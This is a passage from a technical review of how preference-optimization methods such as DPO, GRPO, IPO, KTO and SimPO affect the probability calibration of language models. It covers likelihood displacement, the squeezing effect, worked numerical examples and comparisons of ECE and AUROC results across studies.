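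Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how the network's token vectors are arranged. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a vector for the context. It then converts the logits into probabilities. In their simplified analysis, DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. For example, if the chosen token "No" has the vector (1, 1) and the rejected token "Never" has (2, 0), the difference is (−1, 1). If a third token, "Yes", has the vector (−1, 1), a step in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. "No" now ranks above "Never", but probability has moved from both to "Yes".

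For longer responses, the analysis predicts that the chosen response's probability falls more when the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by sorting pairs by similarity and running DPO on subsets of 512 pairs. In all three models, subsets with more similar pairs showed more displacement. Chosen responses lost probability in the most similar pairs and gained it in the least similar ones, so whether DPO causes displacement depends on the data.

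A stronger claim appears in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which summarizes an analysis concluding that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. The reasoning compares the trained model with the reference model. If the chosen responses follow the reference model's own distribution, as they roughly do after SFT on those responses, then their average log ratio is

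$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\bigr)\le 0$$

and any change to the model lowers it. "Inevitably" goes too far, because real chosen responses don't match the reference distribution exactly, and some of them gained in the UltraFeedback experiment. But the formula is a useful warning about what the average means. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two good responses and training changes the split to 80 and 20. The average log probability falls by 0.22, although the two responses are together as likely as before and the model is now more decided. If training had instead changed an 80-to-20 split into an even one, the average would have fallen by 0.19 while the model became less decided.

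A model's confidence depends on the probability it assigns to its most likely output, so a fall in the probability of the chosen responses does not show whether the model has become more or less confident.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland measured exactly this, after noticing that every response they tracked was losing probability during DPO. They explain the result by what happens when training pushes down a token that was already unlikely. With a step of size $\eta$, lowering the log probability of the rejected token changes the logits by

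$$\Delta z=\eta\,(\pi-e_{y_l})$$

Here $\pi$ is the list of current probabilities and $e_{y_l}$ is a list with 1 for the rejected token and 0 for the rest. The rejected token's logit falls. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of those tokens gets the largest increase.

The following results are for four possible next tokens that start with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The update is a step of size 1, which is much larger than a real one.

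| Token | Before | Fourth token rejected | Second token rejected | First token rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Pushing down an unlikely token takes probability mainly from tokens that no one judged. When the fourth token is rejected, the first gains 0.11, although no one preferred it. The fourth token can lose at most 0.02, so about 0.09 of that gain comes from the second and third tokens, which no one judged either. When the second token is rejected instead, the first gains 0.18, of which 0.14 comes from the rejected token.

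Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in a simple classifier, the rejected option always loses probability and the most likely remaining option always gains it. The effect is stronger when the model's probabilities are already concentrated, which is common after pretraining.

The upward push on the chosen response does not cancel the squeeze, because the two pushes mostly act in different places. As long as the chosen and rejected responses are identical, the pushes cancel. At the first token where they differ, the upward push changes the logits by $e_{y_w}-\pi$ and the downward push by $\pi-e_{y_l}$. The $\pi$ terms cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's logit falls and the others stay the same. If the second token in the example were chosen and the fourth rejected, a step of size 1 would raise the second token's probability from 0.20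 to 0.41 and lower the first's from 0.70 to 0.53. After that, each token of the rejected response follows text that differs from the chosen response. Only the downward push acts there, and it squeezes probability towards whatever the model would most likely have written next.

This account assumes that the logits in each context can be adjusted separately. If they could, the chosen word in the one-word experiments would always have gained probability. It often lost probability, so shared parameters also matter. The squeeze still needs to be tested in real models.

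Ren and Sutherland ran SFT and then DPO on six small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the original responses, rephrased versions of them and unrelated text. All of these became less likely during DPO. The rephrased versions of the chosen response fell faster than the response itself, as one would expect if DPO's upward push on the chosen response were slowing its decline. To find where the probability went, they added up the log probability of the model's top-ranked token at every position in each chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The log probability of the chosen responses themselves had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90. For a text of 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top-ranked token would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

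This is the most direct evidence that DPO concentrates a model's probability on the outputs that were already most likely. It also goes beyond the simple account. The measurements were taken along the chosen text, where the squeeze does not act directly, so the sharpening must have spread there from other contexts. However, eight epochs is a lot of training. Razin and colleagues used one in their UltraFeedback runs, and a short run may show much less sharpening.

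Ren and Sutherland then tested the supposed cause by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. During DPO, other responses lost probability more slowly, and the top-ranked tokens gained it more slowly. In comparisons judged by ChatGPT, the altered model won 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four epochs of it; with Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%. These results support the mechanism, but win rates measure response quality. Also tracking how often the top-ranked answer was right would have made the experiment more informative about calibration.

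*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the squeeze intensifies late in DPO because training keeps making the rejected responses less likely. The $\sigma$ factor in the gradient should counteract this by shrinking the updates, but according to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, it often shrinks them too little when the rejected response is easy to rule out. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push only once a rejected response has become very unlikely, arguing that lowering rejected responses is otherwise a useful part of preference learning. It also warns that a large margin may reflect strong suppression of the rejected response while the chosen one becomes less likely too. The model can end up more confident in text that appears in no preference pair, so describing DPO as overconfident in the chosen responses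 leaves out much of its effect.

### Why sampling from the current model changes the picture

PPO also lowers the probability of some responses, but it samples them from the current model, so the tokens it penalizes are usually ones the model was likely to write. In the table above, penalizing the first token lowers its probability from 0.70 to 0.60 and spreads the difference over the other tokens. Penalizing the unlikely fourth token can still cause a squeeze, but that token appears in only 2% of samples.

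Over many samples these effects balance out exactly. If every sampled token received the same penalty, the average change in the logits would be proportional to

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(\pi-e_i)=\pi-\pi=0$$

When tokens receive different rewards, the average change in the logit of token $i$ is proportional to $\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current model, so the logit rises only if the token's reward is above average. If the first token receives a reward of 1 and the others receive nothing, a step of size 1 raises the first token's probability from 0.70 to 0.76. If only the second token receives the reward, the first token's probability falls to 0.65. These averages leave out the KL penalty, clipping and the noise of small samples, but they still show a real difference from off-policy DPO, which can make a model more confident in its most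 likely answer even if no judge evaluated that answer. On-policy training does so, on average, only when that answer's reward exceeds $\bar r$.

On-policy training can still sharpen a model a great deal, because it often rewards responses the model already produces. Xie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Matsutani and colleagues in which reinforcement learning concentrated a model's reasoning into fewer paths, while SFT spread it over more.

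In on-policy DPO, the loss stays the same, but the current model generates new pairs of responses during training and a judge labels them. Ren and Sutherland offer the weaker squeeze as one reason this variant often performs better than DPO on fixed pairs. On-policy DPO also shows that the relevant difference between DPO and PPO here is at least as much where the responses come from as whether there is a separate reward model. Even ordinary DPO starts close to on-policy if the reference model generated the pairs, but it becomes less so as training makes the rejected responses less likely.

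But sampling from the model can bring back the other problem. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe requests, then used DPO to train the models to refuse more often. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals and so were very similar. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Razin and colleagues then trained the models instead on pairs written by a range of other models, in which the chosen response was always a refusal and the rejected one always complied. With these pairs, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not drop.

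Larger updates may explain part of this contrast, since the learning rate was five times as high for the self-written pairs. Training on the least similar 5% of those pairs, at the same high rate, also prevented the drop. This suggests that similarity caused the drop, although the set contained only about 18 pairs. The models wrote their responses once, before training, so the experiment tests neither PPO nor DPO with continual resampling. It does show that a model's own responses can be poor training data.

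Because of the squeezing effect, DPO on responses that the model was unlikely to write should damage ECE more than AUROC, and the damage should grow with the number of epochs. Suppose a model gives its most likely option a probability of 0.70 on a group of questions and is right on 70% of them. If squeezing raises that probability to 0.81 without changing which option is most likely, accuracy stays at 70% and ECE rises from 0 to 0.11. Squeezing should damage AUROC less because, when two options hold nearly all the probability, it raises the confidence on every question but keeps the questions in the same order. The effect of PPO should depend on how well the reward tracks correctness.

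Neither Ren and Sutherland nor Razin and colleagues connect their results to ECE or AUROC. A controlled test would be to train two copies of the same SFT model with DPO, one on fixed pairs from other models and the other on pairs sampled from the model as it trains, using the same prompts and judge. Adding a PPO run with that judge's scores as the reward would then separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the loss.

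### From long responses to answer letters

DPO sharpens the probabilities of tokens in long responses, but most calibration tests use the probabilities of the letters A to D. Applying the prediction to these tests therefore assumes that the effect carries over to answer letters. Xiao and colleagues claim that preference collapse does carry over. They cite as evidence the ECE of one Llama-3.1 lineage at successive training stages and the poor calibration of four released models.

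These results show that aligned models can be overconfident about answer letters, but they don't show that long responses cause this overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues picked the four models partly because they were badly calibrated. They report how often each model gives the preferred response in a pair the higher probability, but this win rate doesn't measure how much higher. Further training on multiple-choice questions greatly improved calibration and hardly changed the win rate, so confidence in letters can evidently change while the ranking of responses stays much the same. It remains unclear whether the size of the preferences also changed.

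Squeezing may not carry over easily to multiple-choice tests, where the letter is usually the first token of the response. In preference data, the chosen and rejected responses have the same context at that position, the prompt, so the upward push on one token and the downward push on the other change only those two tokens' logits. The squeeze acts directly only later in the text, once the responses differ. It would have to spread from the middle of a long answer about, say, a workout routine to the first token of an exam answer. Ren and Sutherland saw sharpening along the chosen responses, which shows that the squeeze can spread to other text for the same prompt, but an exam answer is much less similar to the training text.

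*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) makes it more plausible that DPO affects probabilities on inputs unlike its training data. It separates the upward and downward pushes in DPO and finds that the upward push does most to move the model towards its final state early in training. Later, on inputs unlike the training data, the downward push does most. Exam questions are unlike most preference data, so if DPO changes the probabilities of the answer letters, the downward push is a plausible cause. However, the finding is about the model's overall movement towards its final state, not its confidence in correct answers.

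A simpler mechanism would be a general increase in the scale of the logits, as Parikh and colleagues suggest. If DPO multiplied all logits by 1.5, answer letters with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 would move to 0.60, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.02 on any question. This is consistent with the early finding that dividing a preference-trained model's logits by 2.5 largely repaired its calibration. However, that finding came from models trained with reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence that DPO in particular increases the scale.

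When a model writes out factual answers, likelihood displacement can also move probability from "Yes" to "yes", or from one wording of a correct answer to another. The probability of a single string then falls even though the model is just as likely to give that answer in some form. Normalizing over the four letters removes part of this problem, but the result would still be misleading if one letter lost more probability to its variants than another. A measurement should add up the probabilities of each option's variants before comparing the options.

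To test the link directly, researchers could save checkpoints throughout a DPO run and measure at each one how strongly the model favours one response in unseen pairs, how probable its top-ranked tokens are in long responses, and how overconfident it is on multiple-choice exam questions absent from the preference data. If all three rose together, that would be suggestive but not enough, since each could simply grow with training time. A stronger test would weaken only the squeezing effect, for example with Ren and Sutherland's altered SFT stage, and compare runs that reach the same preference accuracy. If this also reduced overconfidence in the answer letters, that would support the link. If it changed only the long responses, the overconfidence on multiple-choice questions would need another explanation.

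## IPO, KTO and SimPO: what they change and what has been measured

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses and keeps falling as that margin grows, so the chosen response can lose probability while the loss improves. IPO gives the margin a finite target, and KTO scores each response separately. SimPO keeps both properties of the DPO loss and changes only how the margin is measured, using the average log probability per token and no reference model. If these two properties cause overconfidence, IPO and KTO models should be calibrated differently from DPO models, while SimPO should not remove the overconfidence.

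### IPO stops at a fixed gap

Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) to remove the unbounded margin. Its loss uses the log-ratio gap

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

which is the log of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. DPO's margin is $\beta h$. The IPO loss for one pair is

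$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of regularization, as $\beta$ does in DPO. The loss is zero at $h=1/(2\tau)$ and rises on both sides, so training pushes the gap back if it overshoots. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148.

The target is finite because Azar and colleagues replace the log odds of a preference, which are infinite when judges are unanimous, with the preference probability, which can't exceed 1. If a fraction $p$ of judges prefers the first response, the targets are $1/(2\tau)$ for that fraction and $-1/(2\tau)$ for the rest. The squared loss is lowest when the gap equals the average of these targets, $(p-0.5)/\tau$. For two responses to which the reference model assigns equal probability, the optimal models split their probability as follows.

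| Judges who prefer the response | Its share under DPO, β = 0.1 | Under IPO, τ = 0.1 | Under IPO, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 52% | 51% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 73% | 60% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 95% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 88% |

At $\tau=0.25$, IPO nearly reproduces the split among judges, except near unanimity, where it favors the preferred response less strongly than they do. A pair with a single label still counts as unanimous, so IPO gives the preferred response 88% whether 60% or 100% of people would have agreed with that label. IPO limits the error caused by sparse labels but can't recover the missing information.

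Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on toy problems. In one, they trained models with three possible actions for 18,000 steps on preferences that ranked the actions from best to worst. The DPO model ended up always choosing the top action at every value of $\tau$, while the IPO model stayed close to the uniform reference when $\tau$ was large.

IPO's regularization, like DPO's, constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that if some responses never appear in the data, an IPO model can reach the lowest loss while drifting without limit from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two judged responses probabilities of 0.45 each and a third, unjudged response 0.10. At $\tau=0.1$, a model has zero loss if it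 gives the preferred response 0.0993, the rejected one 0.0007 and the unjudged one 0.90.

The final probabilities also depend on the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected response 1,024 times as likely as the chosen one, perhaps only because it is shorter, reaching zero loss at $\tau=0.1$ reduces that factor to about 7.

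### KTO learns from single responses

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without pairs. Each example in Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is one response with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". The method borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Its loss is the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$, with

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\bigr)&\text{if }y\text{ is desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\bigr)&\text{if }y\text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

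Here $r_\theta$ is the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the current model and its probability under the reference model. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the current model from the reference model. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable responses count, and both are 1 by default. $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to the response. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the value $v$ levels off.

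KTO's value function flattens at both ends. With $u=\beta(r_\theta-z_0)$, an example's weight in the next update is proportional to $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.25 at $u=0$ and 0.0066 at $u=5$ or $u=-5$. DPO gives almost the same weight, 0.0067, to a pair with a margin of 5, so the two methods differ little on well-fitted examples. They differ much more on examples that the model gets badly wrong, since DPO's weight at a margin of −5 is 0.993. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO's low weight on these examples helps it avoid fitting mislabelled ones, at the risk of also ignoring correctly labelled examples that are hard.

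Flattening doesn't put a limit on confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 judges label a response desirable and 40 label it undesirable. With both weights at 1, the average value is

$$0.6\,\sigma(u)+0.4\,\bigl(1-\sigma(u)\bigr)=0.4+0.2\,\sigma(u)$$

which keeps rising with $u$. For a fixed $z_0$, the loss therefore favours making the response as likely as possible, even though 40% of judges object to it. DPO trained on a pair with a 60-to-40 split stops at a margin of log 1.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO resolves contradictory feedback in favour of the majority. In principle, this makes it more prone than DPO to preference collapse when many judges label the same responses, though the small weights may keep a short run well away from that point.

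KTO should be better at preventing likelihood displacement, because it scores each response separately. Suppose that during training the log probability of a chosen response falls by 20 and that of the rejected one by 70. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's margin is 5, so it gives the pair a weight of only 0.0067. If $z_0$ is zero, KTO gives the chosen response a weight of 0.105 and the rejected one 0.0009, so it mainly pushes the chosen response back up. The small weight on the rejected response should also weaken the squeezing effect, which comes from pushing down responses that are already unlikely.

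Ethayarajh and colleagues expect $z_0$ to discourage crude increases in probability, since a model that moves far from the reference raises $z_0$ along with $r_\theta$. But they treat $z_0$ as a constant when they compute each update, so it never directly lowers a probability. They also estimate it from responses matched with the wrong prompts, and this estimate quickly approaches zero if the model has already had SFT on the same desirable responses. $z_0$ therefore restrains the model much less than PPO's KL penalty does.

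### SimPO trains the average probability per token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and divide each response's log probability by its length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The loss is averaged over all pairs, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Because $\beta$ multiplies an average instead of a sum, $\beta$ is much larger than in DPO. Meng and colleagues use $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6.

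Meng and colleagues compare SimPO's margin $\gamma$ with the target in IPO, but IPO penalizes a gap that exceeds its target, while SimPO's loss continues to fall beyond $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ therefore only increases the pressure to separate the responses. SimPO also has no reference model, so it has no explicit penalty for drift. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to limit drift instead. They found that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on chosen responses, stayed reasonably small, but they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

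SimPO directly trains the length-normalized probability of a response, which researchers also use as a confidence measure for free-form answers, while DPO does not. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected response had the higher average log probability. SimPO should therefore change this confidence measure more directly than DPO does. The measure's AUROC could improve if people prefer correct answers, but if they prefer a confident tone or a pleasant format, SimPO would raise the scores of wrong answers with those features.

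Raising SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ made the chosen responses less likely on average and their log probabilities more spread out, while the quality of the model's output first improved and then declined. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between fitting the true rewards and keeping a "well-calibrated likelihood", but leave it to future work. Their evidence is the distribution of log probabilities, which doesn't show how often the model's answers are right.

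### Why the margins are hard to compare

Under DPO and SimPO, the predicted preference reaches 99% when the expression inside $\sigma$ reaches 4.6. The table shows the differences in log probability this requires, alongside IPO's target and the point at which KTO reaches 99% of its maximum value. The last column assumes every response has 200 tokens.

| Method | Requirement | Equivalent for 200 tokens |
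|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | log-ratio gap of 46 | 0.23 per token |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | log-ratio gap of 5 | 0.025 per token |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | log ratio of one response 46 above $z_0$ | 0.23 per token |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | gap of 2.8 per token | 560 in total |

The figures depend heavily on the settings, so they don't show that SimPO makes a model over a hundred times as overconfident as IPO. For their baselines, Meng and colleagues searched values of $\tau$ from 0.01 to 1, which gave IPO targets from 50 down to 0.5. The target of 50, at $\tau=0.01$, is above the 46 that DPO needs at $\beta=0.1$.

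IPO training settles at a gap of 5. The other losses keep falling as the gap grows, so their figures are arbitrary points that a run may never reach. Since a log probability can't exceed zero, a SimPO gap of 2.8 requires the rejected response's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of about 0.06 or less, even if the model is certain of every chosen token. Meng and colleagues trained for one epoch at learning rates of at most one millionth, so many pairs may have stayed far below that gap.

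SimPO's gap includes any difference that existed before training, while the gaps for DPO and IPO measure only the change from the reference model. Like DPO's margin, the margins in these methods do not measure confidence in an answer.

### Calibration measurements of the variants

A limited literature search found no study that reports ECE for IPO, KTO or SimPO alongside DPO or PPO models trained from the same starting point. It also found none for odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines SFT on the chosen response with a preference term in one stage (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026). Such a study may exist, but for now the predictions about all four methods lack a controlled test. Xie and colleagues compared the calibration of SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO, but did not include any of these four methods.

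In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO models from one LLaMA-7B SFT model on the same mix of instruction-following and safety data, which is close to the design needed to compare their calibration. They scored factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity (whether a refusal comes with helpful alternatives) and diversity. DPO and KTO were the most factual on data unlike the training set. The methodology includes no ECE, AUROC or other comparison of a model's confidence with its accuracy, and the paper's "confidence intervals" describe uncertainty in the scores.

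Of the five measures, diversity is the closest to confidence. Janiak and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and compared their meaning and wording, and the combined diversity scores were similar across methods. A calibrated model's answers should vary more when it is more likely to be wrong, but an average over all prompts can't show whether they do. On questions with known answers, researchers could use the same 16 samples to check whether more frequent answers are more likely to be correct.

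Differences in accuracy would complicate any comparison by ECE. Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and reported the following accuracies, in percent, for models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| | Start | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
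| GSM8K | 68.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

If all five trained models were equally confident and overconfident throughout, the DPO model's ECE on GSM8K would be 0.15 higher than the ORPO model's solely because its accuracy is lower. On MMLU the largest such difference would be about 0.01, so MMLU would give a much cleaner comparison of calibration. The ranking by GSM8K accuracy also differs between studies. With Mistral-7B models trained on UltraFeedback, Meng and colleagues measured 42.2% for ORPO and 38.5% for KTO, while Ethayarajh and colleagues measured 36.5% for ORPO and 53.5% for KTO.

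A fair test would also have to tune the learning rate for each method. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, so a shared rate could make KTO look better calibrated only because it changed the model less.

### Other meanings of "calibration"

Some preference methods have "calibration" in their names but don't try to match confidence to correctness. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, instead match the implicit reward to the scale of the true reward. Their condition for calibration is

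$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

When only preference labels are available, Cal-DPO sets the true reward to 1/2 for the chosen response and −1/2 for the rejected one. It adds two squared penalties to a DPO-style loss, which pull the log ratios of policy to reference probability towards $1/(2\beta)$ for the chosen response and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the rejected one. At $\beta=0.1$ the targets are 5 and −5. In the paper's experiment on UltraFeedback, DPO made the chosen responses less likely than they were under the reference model, while Cal-DPO made them more likely.

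Xiao, Yuan and colleagues distinguish their condition from the agreement between confidence and correctness. A model can satisfy the condition exactly and still be overconfident, because the condition describes the optimum that RLHF and DPO share, apart from the normalizing factor, and that optimum can be overconfident. Cal-DPO may still affect ordinary calibration as a side effect, by limiting displacement and giving the gap a finite target.

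Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the word in yet another sense: better responses should have higher likelihoods. The version that Meng and colleagues tested has the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The first term becomes zero once the chosen response leads by $\delta$, leaving only the SFT term, with weight $\lambda$. A model can rank every pair correctly and still assign far too much probability to its answers.

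CDPO, from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), has a different purpose from Cal-DPO despite the similar name. It continues training a DPO model on a dataset built to calibrate confidence, so its results are relevant to whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

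## Experiments that train both kinds of method from the same model

Xie and colleagues come close to a direct comparison of DPO and PPO from one starting model, but they use GRPO with automatic rewards instead of PPO with a reward model.

### SFT, GRPO and DPO on seven tasks

Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open chat model, for 1,600 steps each, one with SFT, one with GRPO and one with DPO. All three copies used the same data, with 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks. In four tasks, the model chooses a label: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA, AG News (the topic of an article) and HellaSwag (the best continuation of a text). For these, confidence is the normalized probability of the chosen label. The other three tasks, GSM8K and two versions of the trivia set TriviaQA (with and without retrieved documents), require free-form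 answers, so confidence is the normalized probability of "Yes" when the model judges its own answer.

The table averages the per-task results. Mean confidence comes from the published results for each bin.

| Tasks | Measure | Start | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with labels | Accuracy | 82.0% | 88.7% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| | Mean confidence | 98.5% | 88.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| | ECE | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.139 | 0.120 |
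| | AUROC | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.778 | 0.791 |
| Three with free-form answers | Accuracy | 73.1% | 73.1% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| | ECE | 0.161 | 0.049 | 0.131 | 0.114 |
| | AUROC | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.851 | 0.777 |
| All seven | Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| | ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| | AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO both made confidence less reliable. Both models are far worse calibrated than the SFT model, but their ECE is lower than the starting model's, by 0.028 for GRPO and 0.046 for DPO. The DPO model therefore has the lower ECE of the two, but it is worse by AUROC, which fell by 0.021 with DPO and rose by 0.003 with GRPO.

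On the label tasks, DPO had a lower ECE than GRPO almost entirely because the DPO model was more accurate. Both methods raised mean confidence from 98.5% to 99.4%, but the DPO model's accuracy was 2 percentage points higher. If accuracy had stayed at 82.0%, both models would have had an ECE of about 0.174, slightly above the starting value.

The AUROC difference comes from one task, GSM8K. Without it, average AUROC was 0.812 for the starting model and 0.811 for both the GRPO and the DPO model. On GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.799 under GRPO and fell to 0.629 under DPO. When answers are sorted by confidence and split into tenths, the DPO model was right on 82% of those in the lowest tenth. In the other nine tenths, its accuracy ranged from 93% to 98% with no clear upward trend, so higher confidence there did little to predict correctness. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 73% in the lowest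 tenth to about 98% or 99% in the highest tenths.

Saturation may explain the loss on GSM8K, because answers that share a self-evaluation score of exactly 1 can't be ranked against each other. Xie and colleagues don't report how many answers had that score. The DPO model also got only 6% of GSM8K questions wrong, so its AUROC depends on relatively few errors.

On TriviaQA without documents, the DPO model's mean confidence and accuracy were both 53%, yet its ECE was 0.172. In the four least confident tenths of its answers, its confidence was close to 0, although 14% to 27% were right. In the five most confident tenths, it was close to 1, although only 62% to 90% were right. GRPO produced the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.191. The starting model had an ECE of 0.255, with a mean confidence of 72% and an accuracy of 54%. Training moved the point at which confidence jumps from 0 to 1. Xie and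 colleagues attribute the falls in ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't explain the fall under DPO here, because DPO slightly lowered accuracy.

### What the design could detect

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had been trained with GRPO before the experiment began. Its mean confidence on the label tasks was 98.5%, which left at most 1.5 points for further training to add. The experiment could therefore hardly detect a difference between the methods, even if one sharpens a model much more than the other. Starting from an SFT model that had never had reinforcement learning would have made the test more sensitive.

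The high starting confidence may also have limited GRPO's learning. GRPO drew eight answers to each prompt and learned from differences in their rewards. If a model gives one label a probability of 0.99, all eight answers agree 92% of the time, which leaves no differences to learn from. In at least eight of the ten confidence bins for each label task, the starting model's average confidence rounded to 1.000. DPO's pairs always contained a right and a wrong label, even when the model would rarely have written the right one. This could explain why DPO gained more accuracy, and therefore why its ECE was lower.

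The settings also gave both methods nearly the same target. Suppose the answer is "yes" to 70 of 100 questions that a model can't tell apart, and the reference model gives "yes" and "no" equal odds. With Xie and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.05, the optimum for DPO puts the odds of "yes" at $(0.7/0.3)^{20}$, or about 23 million to 1. Their GRPO run used a KL coefficient of 0.001. The expected rewards of the two answers are 0.7 and 0.3, so the optimum of the KL-penalized objective puts the odds at $e^{400}$ to 1. Penalties this weak let both methods push the model close to certainty. A human-preference run with a stronger penalty might show a difference between the methods.

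The training used no human preferences. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the label tasks and the self-evaluation questions, DPO's chosen response was the correct label and its rejected response was a randomly drawn wrong one. For the free-form answers, the chosen response was a correct answer that the starting model had written, and the rejected response was an empty string. These pairs reward the model for answering at all and don't contrast good reasoning with bad. The experiment therefore leaves out a main suspected cause of overconfidence after preference training: judges reward qualities other than correctness.

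The training questions also came from the same seven benchmarks as the test questions, so the results show calibration on familiar tasks. Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the average ECE difference of 0.018 between GRPO and DPO could partly reflect chance.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that GRPO models were worse calibrated than SFT models. SFT reduced ECE to about 0.07 on CommonsenseQA and 0.04 on a content-moderation dataset, and the improvement carried over to data unlike the training set. GRPO models were 3% more accurate on average but remained extremely overconfident. However, the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, while the SFT models gave only the decision. A written argument for option B makes the letter B very likely to follow, so some of the extra confidence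 may come from the reasoning text rather than the GRPO objective.

### Whether GRPO can stand in for PPO

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compared GRPO and PPO directly and found a large difference in calibration.

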